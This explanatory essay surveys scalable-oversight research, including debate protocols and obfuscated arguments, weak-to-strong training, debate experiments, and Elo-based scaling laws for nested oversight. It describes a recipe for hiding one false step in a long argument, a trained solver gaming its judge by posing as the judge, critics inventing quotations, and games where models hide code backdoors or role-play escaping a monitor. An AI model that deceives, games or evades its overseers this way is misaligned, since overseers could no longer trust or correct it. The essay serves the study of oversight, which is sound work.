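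Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false, because a true claim can't imply a false one. Bob can't say which one is false without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each assertion by splitting it in the same way, using new claims that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false.

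If the argument has, say, 1,000 steps and one is false, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that step to challenge. A judge who checked 100 steps at random would miss it nine times in ten. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 900 steps, which is hardly better than reading the whole argument.

The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can also run to 1,000 steps. A dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument contains a mistake while admitting they can't find it. Whether the argument is honest or not, the judge sees a long series of steps that all seem to hold up and an objector who can't point to an error. Ruling against such objectors rewards obfuscation, but ruling for them rewards empty objections.

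Prime numbers provide another example, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes, and finding those primes is far harder than showing that they exist. Alice says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number.

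Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find. They found no such giveaway in the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an indistinguishable obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

The team tested only one kind of question and did not systematically check whether other experts could find the flaws, so we can't tell from the experiments how common the problem would be elsewhere. But we don't need the experiments to know that obfuscation is possible, because Alice's recipe works on any false claim for which she can find enough unsettled side claims.

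Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These conclusions have a proof short enough to write out and check in polynomial time, if the checker may also make random choices. This limit greatly narrows what debate can establish, because the debaters can no longer vouch for an exponentially large tree by exploring one branch of it.

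MA does not set a fixed ceiling on the capability of the debaters. More powerful systems can write longer arguments, which may be much too long for an unaided person to follow. Debate struggles with knowledge that a system did not get from an argument. An experienced physicist can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because it resembles many past problems, yet be unable to write a proof that would make a layperson 90% confident. If AI systems come to rely increasingly on this kind of judgement, debate may stay reliable but apply to a shrinking share of their knowledge.

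### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to stop the debaters from leaving anything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work, with the judge doing much less.

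In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, the honest debaters do work roughly proportional to T log T, but the number of human judgements stays the same however large T becomes. If an argument has 1,000 steps, Bob goes through them all and finds the false one. He can do this because the theorem assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any single step.

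The drawback is that someone has to write the full argument in a form people could check. For example, a system that submits a change to a company's software would have to document why every piece of the code works and answer each plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. The debaters then have to go back to splitting claims and following one branch, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

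Human judgement is also noisy. Perhaps three in four reviewers will say yes when asked whether a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having Alice state the probability of a yes for each such question. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge asks a number of people the question and compares it with the share who say yes.

Small errors in these probabilities could add up. Suppose a procedure approves a document only if 1,000 separate judgements are all favourable, and the correct probability of each being favourable is 100%. If Alice lowers each probability to 99.9%, nobody will notice any single change, but the chance of approval falls from 100% to about 37%.

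The theorem therefore needs a stability assumption. If no individual answer's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability must change by less than K times δ, for some fixed number K. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K². For a task of a million steps, K² is only 100 if K is 10, but it equals the number of steps if K is 1,000. In the worst case, K is about as large as the number of steps. The guarantee still holds, but the method no longer saves any work over checking everything.

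A constant number of human answers can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require millions of human answers to settle one disputed step. These constants come from a proof, and nobody has proposed running the protocol with them.

### Asking for odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol meant to overcome obfuscation without making anyone write out the whole argument. The protocol makes Alice, instead of Bob, responsible for finding an error.

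Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them but does not have to say which is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

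In the earlier obfuscated argument, Bob says that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and that each has a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice can gain only by picking a step where she can predict whether that figure is too high or too low. Her trick worked because she didn't know where the flaw was either, but that same ignorance now keeps her from picking such a step reliably, so her expected gain is zero.

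The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. Her expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim and ρ measures stability. Second, for every prover, honest or not, some estimator can keep her average reward in line with how often she is right, using only a limited amount of extra computation. If she is right with probability p, her average reward is at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a margin the estimator can shrink by computing more.

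For example, with ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. A prover who is right 60% of the time earns at most about 0.009 plus the margin. If the margin is small enough, training will favour the honest prover.

An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found it effective, based on 200 out of 300 studies. About 50 of those 200 would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority. If each of the 200 has a 1 in 4 chance of being mistaken, the conclusion can be wrong with probability 1, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, the conclusion can be wrong with probability 1 when each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, so ρ is 1,000.

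An unstable argument does not let a dishonest prover win, because the second part of the theorem doesn't require stability. But an honest prover may lose, because Bob can cast slight doubt on many subclaims at once, and the protocol will then reject a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments when the reasoning is unstable. Their protocol therefore gives up some usefulness to preserve safety, and it may be unable to settle some questions even when both debaters know the answer.

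If the eighty-page safety report's conclusion depends on one test, the revealing file name is enough to undo the whole argument. Alice would need several tests that do not share that weakness, so that no single mistake could reverse the conclusion. Such a report would take more work to write, but readers would have better reason to trust it.

Stability also determines how many debates training requires. With d rounds, developers have to run on the order of ρ^d debates before they get a useful training signal, which is about a million for ρ = 4 and ten rounds. In the prime-counting debate, ρ is 2 because both halves must be correct for the total to be correct. With 20 rounds, ρ^d is again about a million, the same as the number of leaves, so prover-estimator debate saves nothing over checking every leaf. It helps when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each round, as with a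 conclusion that draws on many partly independent pieces of evidence.

Another reason the number of subclaims per round, q, has to stay small is that the amount of computation Bob must do includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. In practice, Alice would have to present her 1,000 steps in small groups over several rounds.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It shows that the rewards push the prover towards correct answers, but not that the judge will be right about any particular question. Under the theorem's assumptions, a system at the intended equilibrium of training answers all but a small share of questions correctly. Someone relying on a single answer to a very high-stakes question would want a stronger guarantee.

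The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly. That definition concerned changes in the probability of one subclaim given the others, whereas the corrected definition concerns the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three computer scientists found and fixed the error, joined the paper as authors, and published the correction with the original team in July 2026.

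In comments on the result, Irving adds the condition that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if the two debaters are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that Bob cannot answer, so a trusted older model could not safely play Bob against a much more capable new one.

### Doing without the second debater

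Debate uses two debaters because it has to handle human judgement. An older result shows that a single untrusted system can convince a weak verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But its proof requires a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement, so theorists treat human judgement as an "oracle", a box that answers questions without showing how. The 2018 result on debate still holds when an oracle is involved, but the single-system result does not.

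Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able systems, at least one of which tells the truth, and they look for conditions under which one system would be enough. In their main setting, the computation is "robust", meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. If more than 1% of the answers had to be wrong to change the result, the judge could spot-check on the order of 100 of them instead of checking them all. The paper also gives a protocol for cases in which the oracle has a simple algebraic form, as a suitably encoded database does.

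A single-system protocol needs a condition like robustness. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, a verifier with no second debater to point out errors has to check them all.

This is much the same condition that appeared in both repairs to debate. In the example with 1,000 steps, if the conclusion could be false only when at least 200 steps were false, a judge who checked 11 steps at random would have a better than 90% chance of finding a false one. If one false step were enough to make the conclusion false, the judge might have only that one to find, and would have to check 900 steps for a 90% chance. The range of these methods therefore depends on the structure of the arguments as well as on how capable the AI system is.

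Redundancy can make some arguments more robust. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. For parts of an argument that depend on every step, such as a mathematical proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters supply a Lean proof and use debate for the rest. It is still unclear how much of the reasoning that matters for AI safety is too informal for Lean but too dependent on every step for debate.

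### What amplification needs from people

In iterated amplification, a person combines an AI system's answers to easier questions, and no opponent looks for flaws. The method can work without limit only if any question the system can answer can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to handle. Researchers call this the factored cognition hypothesis. People must also handle the pieces well enough that errors don't build up as the tree of questions grows.

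The counterpart to obfuscation here is a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer, as Barnes and Christiano described it in discussing their project's results. Such a decomposition may produce a wrong answer, and distinguishing it from a good one sometimes requires unpacking the whole tree.

Repetition helps against random mistakes. If eleven people each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. But if they all share a misconception, asking more people doesn't help. Irving describes debate and amplification as ways to speed up an enormous calculation made of human judgements. If people are systematically biased, the calculation can give the wrong result even when a method speeds it up perfectly. In safety research, for example, he says people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work.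 A calculation that combined a million such judgements would still be too optimistic.

Some protocols may tolerate some kinds of systematic error, and Irving wants more research on which. No amount of extra computing will by itself correct a mistake that every judge makes.

### Looking for the case that breaks the method

Barnes and Christiano's larger aim was to find a way to learn anything an AI model knows. If a model recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences, people should be able to find out what those consequences are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, called this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

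ARC's report of that year illustrates it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted footage would look normal, though the system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using that internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the information in the internal state gives the same answers as one that states what a person watching the footage would believe.

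ARC's researchers studied this with a worst-case method. One person proposes a way of training the reporter. Another tries to describe a possible AI system for which the training would produce the wrong kind of reporter. The system must be consistent with what people know about machine learning, but it can be unlikely. If they find one, the proposal has failed and the researchers try another.

One proposal was to favour simple reporters, in the hope that honest translation is simpler than imitating a person. The counterexample is a system that represents the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge would be more complex than modelling a human observer. The 2021 report ended without a proposal that withstood this kind of counterexample testing.

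This method suits Christiano's demand for techniques that work at every level of capability, because it does not depend on guessing which systems people will build. For the same reason, a counterexample is weak evidence about any particular system. A proposal that fails on a very unfamiliar kind of mind might still work on the next several generations of AI. The failures show that nobody had a training method with a worst-case guarantee, but they don't show at what level of capability the rejected proposals would have stopped working.

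### Irving's judgement

Geoffrey Irving has worked on the theory of debate since 2018 and co-wrote both repairs described above. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence. In August 2026 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." He said nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work reliably on a superintelligent system, even in a simplified mathematical setting.

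A month earlier, Irving and his co-authors had published the corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate, but it applies only if the prover can answer the subclaims and present them as a stable argument, and if humans judge the lowest-level subclaims correctly. Nobody has shown that the questions developers most need to settle meet these conditions. Irving was also describing a more demanding setting to 80,000 Hours, in which an AI system has superhuman rules of thumb and may be unable to justify them step by step.

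Irving thinks obfuscation threatens every form of scalable oversight, including amplification and constitutional AI. A system might be good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding the evidence against it that should outweigh it. He said there was a good chance, though no certainty, that developers will run into this problem if they push these methods past the point where people can reliably supervise. They may not have seen it yet because today's models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, well before the debate is long enough to hide much.

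Irving said the companies' present approach, which combines oversight with training for good character and close monitoring, could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. He also expects superintelligence within two or three years, which leaves little time to find such an argument.

No one has proved that unlimited oversight is impossible, either. The impossibility result that Chen and colleagues cite concerns protocols with a single AI system, so it does not rule out a better form of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether their stability condition is necessary or whether another protocol could work without it.

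Irving hopes AI systems will help answer such questions, and Resolution plans to rely heavily on automation. He argued that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. A checked proof would establish that a protocol works under its stated assumptions, but researchers would still have to run tests with people to learn whether human judgements and arguments satisfy those assumptions.

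## How fast does oversight weaken as the gap in ability grows?

The theorems about debate give conditions under which a judge can trust the outcome, but not how often a real judge will be wrong or how much more often as the debaters improve. Measuring this requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does for work beyond every expert's ability. Researchers therefore recreate the capability gap at lower levels of ability, on tasks where they can check the overseer's verdicts.

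### Recreating the gap at a lower level

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end.

Cotra's example, as Bowman and colleagues retell it, is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with plenty of debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They might ask each question in many ways and accept only answers that stay the same and come with sensible evidence. Once they are satisfied, doctors review the advice. If it contains errors,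 the researchers change the method and try again. They are looking for a method that works on the first attempt, because when a system is better than every doctor, there will be no more capable experts to review its advice.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which participants could only chat with the model and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read a story in full. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The samples were small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each, but the participants made these gains without a special protocol.

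Julian Michael, who has run several debate experiments, explains the reasoning behind sandwiching in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using it could reliably judge work above their own level. This assumes that the gap above experts resembles the gap below them. It may not, because a non-expert who struggles with a medical question is facing ideas that some people already understand, while a superhuman system might use ideas that nobody understands.

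A sandwiching experiment also measures oversight at only one gap in ability. To see a trend, researchers have to vary the gap, which is much easier with AI models because they come in a range of sizes. Most later experiments therefore use a weaker model in place of the human overseer.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues did this in their weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI in 2023, with models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation spanned seven orders of magnitude. Besides training the strong model on the weak model's labels, they trained another copy of it on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure compares the scores of the weak model and the two strong ones:

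performance gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or half of the gap. A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

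The effect of the gap on recovery depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, strong students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and larger students recovered more, often over 50%. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less. Recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, as reward models do in RLHF. Recovery on this task was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap was fairly small.

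Some remedies helped a great deal on particular tasks. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On the language tasks, this raised median recovery across the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training through two models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, helped on chess but brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

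When the gap was large, students often improved at first but got worse before finishing one pass through the data, because they had started to learn the teacher's mistakes. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similarly warns against training the strong model on weak labels for too long, and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. AI agents have since found better ways to do this training.

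Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their figures may be too encouraging. First, their strong models had already seen human-level answers to similar tasks in text written by people. No such text exists for superhuman answers, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit. Second, future systems will know very well how people judge things, whereas the strong models in the experiment had little reason to have learned how a smaller model errs. Future systems could therefore copy their overseers' mistakes more easily than these models did.

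### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

In weak-to-strong training the overseer gets no help, but debate experiments measure what a weak judge can do when stronger models argue in front of it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions with two possible answers about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a tool marked genuine quotations as verified.

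For comparison, some judges heard from only one AI adviser, which was assigned the right answer to defend half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Researchers call this setup "consultancy" and use it as a rough stand-in for RLHF, where nobody argues the other side either.

| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
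| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser did, because the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones.

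In Khan's experiment, the debaters were stronger than the judge only because they could see the story. Verified quotations work very well for that kind of gap, but other advantages, such as a physicist's intuition, come with no passage to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On every task, debate beat a single adviser who was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the judge was a weaker model that could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. More persuasive debaters still improved accuracy, though less than in Khan's experiment.

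More recent work has begun to explain these uneven results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had one model propose an answer and a copy of it act as critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how many points the judge's score improved compared with hearing from the proposer alone. The score is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

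| Task | Debating model | Judge | Debating model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

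The two pairs with by far the widest gaps in solving ability, both on logic puzzles, were among the three that gained from debate. But the researchers found that this gap predicted gains less well than whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did far less checking once it had the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, it makes sense that a wider gap would both help and hurt, because a stronger critic has more to contribute but a weaker judge can make less use of it.

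The best oversight method may change with the size of the gap in ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the consensus format than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Those figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The consensus format also depends on how trustworthy the advisers are, since two models with the same blind spot would agree on the same mistake.

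Human judges may get more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) staged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about technologies unfamiliar to most people. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. A single adviser made no significant difference. Weighted voting among several people did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

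Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had less room to improve than the people did. The human result is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% on a choice between two answers is far from reliable oversight.

Suitable tasks for such experiments are becoming hard to find, because researchers need questions that strong models still get wrong and that have reliable answer keys. Elasky's team report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that their models had already mastered several well-known test sets, and that the answer keys of others contained too many errors to be usable.

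### When the debaters train against the judge

In most of these debates, the debaters had no chance to learn from the judge's decisions. Oversight is harder when the overseer provides the reward for training, because the system gets thousands of attempts to find out what the judge will accept. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on questions about stories the judge couldn't see, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Khan's team had used the same favourable kind of gap.

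Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed that advantage. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge that set the rewards, and it did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In one training run, the judge saw just the proposed solution. In another, the model was also trained as a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge assessed it and gained whatever reward the solver lost.

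Without a critic, the solver learned to game the judge. It inserted comments that posed as the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training it was doing this or something similar in about 90% of its answers. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one.

A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the remaining difference. Kenton's team call this figure the performance gap recovered, as Burns did, but the two percentages aren't comparable. Burns measured the gap from the weak supervisor's own score, while Kenton's team measured it from the score of the strong model trained without a critic.

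The team then widened the gap by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Gaming set in faster. But when the solver could also reply to the critic, accuracy recovered to nearly the level reached with the better judge and no reply. The solver's reply had made no difference with the better judge. This is fairly direct evidence that a longer debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

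Critics facing the weakened judge sometimes invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but their own 150-word limit may leave too little space to explain a subtle error. The gap in ability was also modest, since the judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself and the trained model 75%.

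### Two curves instead of one

Most of these studies compare only a few levels of ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set out to fit curves that would apply to many kinds of oversight. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and give every model two ratings in each game, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the overseen system's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

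p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, and one 800 points behind wins one in 101.

Engels and colleagues then compare these ratings with each model's general ability. For that they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They expect the relationship to have two plateaus with a slope between them:

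| General rating, g | Rating in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ or below | E₁ | A toddler at chess, who always loses |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | E₁ + α(g − g₁) | A chess player who is still improving |
| g₂ or above | E₂ | A perfect player of noughts and crosses, who can't get any better |

The slope, α, is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. The overseer and the model it oversees each have their own slope. If the overseer's is steeper, general progress in AI makes oversight easier, as long as developers keep upgrading their overseers. If the overseen model's is steeper, oversight gets harder even when both sides improve equally in general ability.

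The team fitted these curves to four games. In Debate, the judge reads three rounds of argument and picks a side. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, a second plays the monitor, and a third decides what happens.

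The success rates below are estimates for a general gap of 400 points. They allow for intermediate overseers wherever these would help.

| Game | Overseer's slope | Overseen system's slope | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rising | About flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rising, and the steeper of the two | Rising | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rising | About flat | 9.4% |

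At this gap, the judge in Debate can barely tell who is right, because its success rate is close to the 50% it would get by tossing a coin. That rate is much higher than in the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

Wargames has favourable slopes but the worst result, because the overseer starts so far behind and a steep slope helps only once the overseer has improved enough. By the Elo formula, a success rate of at most 9.4% means that the first overseer is rated at least about 390 points below the system it oversees.

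Over this range, the steep slope in Backdoor Code, which looks the most alarming, reflects programming skill more than any improvement at deception. More capable models were better at producing a fault that worked as intended without breaking the rest of the program. When they succeeded, the overseer caught the fault about as often as it caught the weaker models' faults.

The 400-point estimates also go beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a span of 274 points, so no game in the study had a gap of 400. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that no model reaches the upper plateau. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

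Engels and colleagues list other limitations. They prompted models to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. Many of the faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. Real debaters might collude against the judge, and a model that role-plays an escape might be unable to carry one out. Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as what models can do. It is unclear from these limitations whether the estimates are too high or too low, so the slopes are more useful than the percentages. Developers could remeasure the slopes with newer models and more realistic tasks.

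### Building a chain of overseers

In nested oversight, a developer crosses a large gap in ability in several smaller steps. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger. If that works, the stronger model becomes the next overseer, and so on up to the system the developer wants to use. Every step has to succeed, because a failure at any step lets an untrustworthy system become an overseer.

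Engels and colleagues work out when this helps. Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, and let D be the gap between their ratings in the oversight game itself, which the paper calls the domain gap. If both slopes equal 1 and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

P = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

In each game, the overseen system leads by D − G + G/n. It would lead by D − G against an overseer of equal general ability, and being one step ahead adds G/n.

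Suppose the general gap between the first overseer and the final system is 800 points but the domain gap is 0, so the system is no better at evading that overseer than the overseer is at catching it. Each overseer then has an 800-point advantage against a system as capable as itself. A single 800-point step uses up that advantage, and the overseer wins only half the time. With two steps of 400 points, each overseer keeps a 400-point advantage and wins its game ten times in eleven, so the chance that both win is (10/11)², or about 83%.

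| Number of steps | Overseer's advantage in each game | Chance each step succeeds | Whole chain, domain gap 0 | Whole chain, domain gap 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 90.9% | 83% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 600 | 96.9% | 88% | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 640 | 97.5% | 88% | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 720 | 98.4% | 85% | below 0.001% |
| 20 | 760 | 98.8% | 78% | below 0.001% |
| 100 | 792 | 99.0% | 35% | below 0.001% |

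(The second and third columns apply to the domain gap of 0.)

The best chain has four or five steps. The overseer's advantage can't exceed 800 points, however small the steps are, so each step has at least about a 1% risk of failure. Past five steps, the extra chances to fail add more risk than the smaller gaps remove.

With a domain gap of 1,200, the overseen system has a 400-point lead even when the two sides are equally capable. A single step succeeds about one time in a thousand, and adding steps lowers the chance of success further because the overseer is likely to lose each game. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

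The formula treats the steps as independent, but real steps may not be. An error could carry over from one overseer to the next, or a later overseer might notice what an earlier one missed. The team did not run any chains. The closest thing to a test is the 2023 chess experiment, where two intermediate models helped, but the same experiment found no benefit on the preference task.

### What an endless chain would need

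For a method to have indefinite scalability through nested oversight, the chain would have to continue for as long as AI systems keep improving. Let p₁ be the probability that the first step fails, p₂ the probability that the second fails if the first has succeeded, and so on. The chance that no step ever fails is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no single step is certain to fail, this product stays above zero only when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If every step carries the same nonzero risk, however small, the sum is infinite, and the chance of at least one failure approaches 1 as steps are added.

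If each step has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of no failure after n steps is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 34 steps. Engels and colleagues convert this into a "control half-life" by multiplying the number of steps by the time between them. With a new generation of AI every six months, 34 steps take 17 years. If AI research sped up to one generation a month, they would take less than three years.

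If the risk of failure halves at each step, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, the risks add up to only 4%, and an endless chain has a 96% chance of never failing. If the risk shrinks more slowly, as 2% divided by the step number, the sum is infinite and the chain is certain to fail eventually. Even then, the chance of no failure stays above one half for hundreds of trillions of steps. A chain that doesn't scale indefinitely can therefore still last longer than anyone could need.

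The slopes determine which of these cases applies. If the slopes are equal and the steps stay the same size, the risk is the same at every step. With the 800-point advantage from the earlier example and steps of 200 points, the risk is about 3% per step, and the chance of no failure falls to one half after 22 steps. If the overseer's slope is 1.5 and the other slope is 1, the overseer's advantage grows by 100 points at every step. The odds of failure then shrink by a constant factor at each step, so their sum is finite, and an endless chain has a 93% chance of never failing.

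That result holds only if the overseer's slope continues forever. On the curve with two plateaus, an overseer eventually reaches its maximum skill at the game. Its advantage then stops growing, and the risk stops shrinking or starts to rise.

A developer who needs only a few generations of AI can accept a constant risk of failure at each step. If that risk were 2%, five steps would all succeed about 90% of the time. But 2% is hard to achieve. In the four games, the best chains across an estimated 400 points failed almost half the time in Debate and more than 85% of the time in the other three.

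## Is it enough to oversee AI that can take over alignment research?

The main argument for accepting bounded scalability is that a chain of overseers may only need to extend to a system that can do alignment research. Suppose a developer can trust its oversight method for two more generations of AI, and the second can do this research as well as the best people. The developer can then run thousands of copies of that system and have them work on a better method. The old method never has to oversee superintelligence, because a new one will have replaced it by then.

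### A smaller target

Leike made the argument in March 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimum viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike wanted a system just good enough to help find better alignment techniques, not a permanent solution to alignment. Developers could then use those techniques on the next system.

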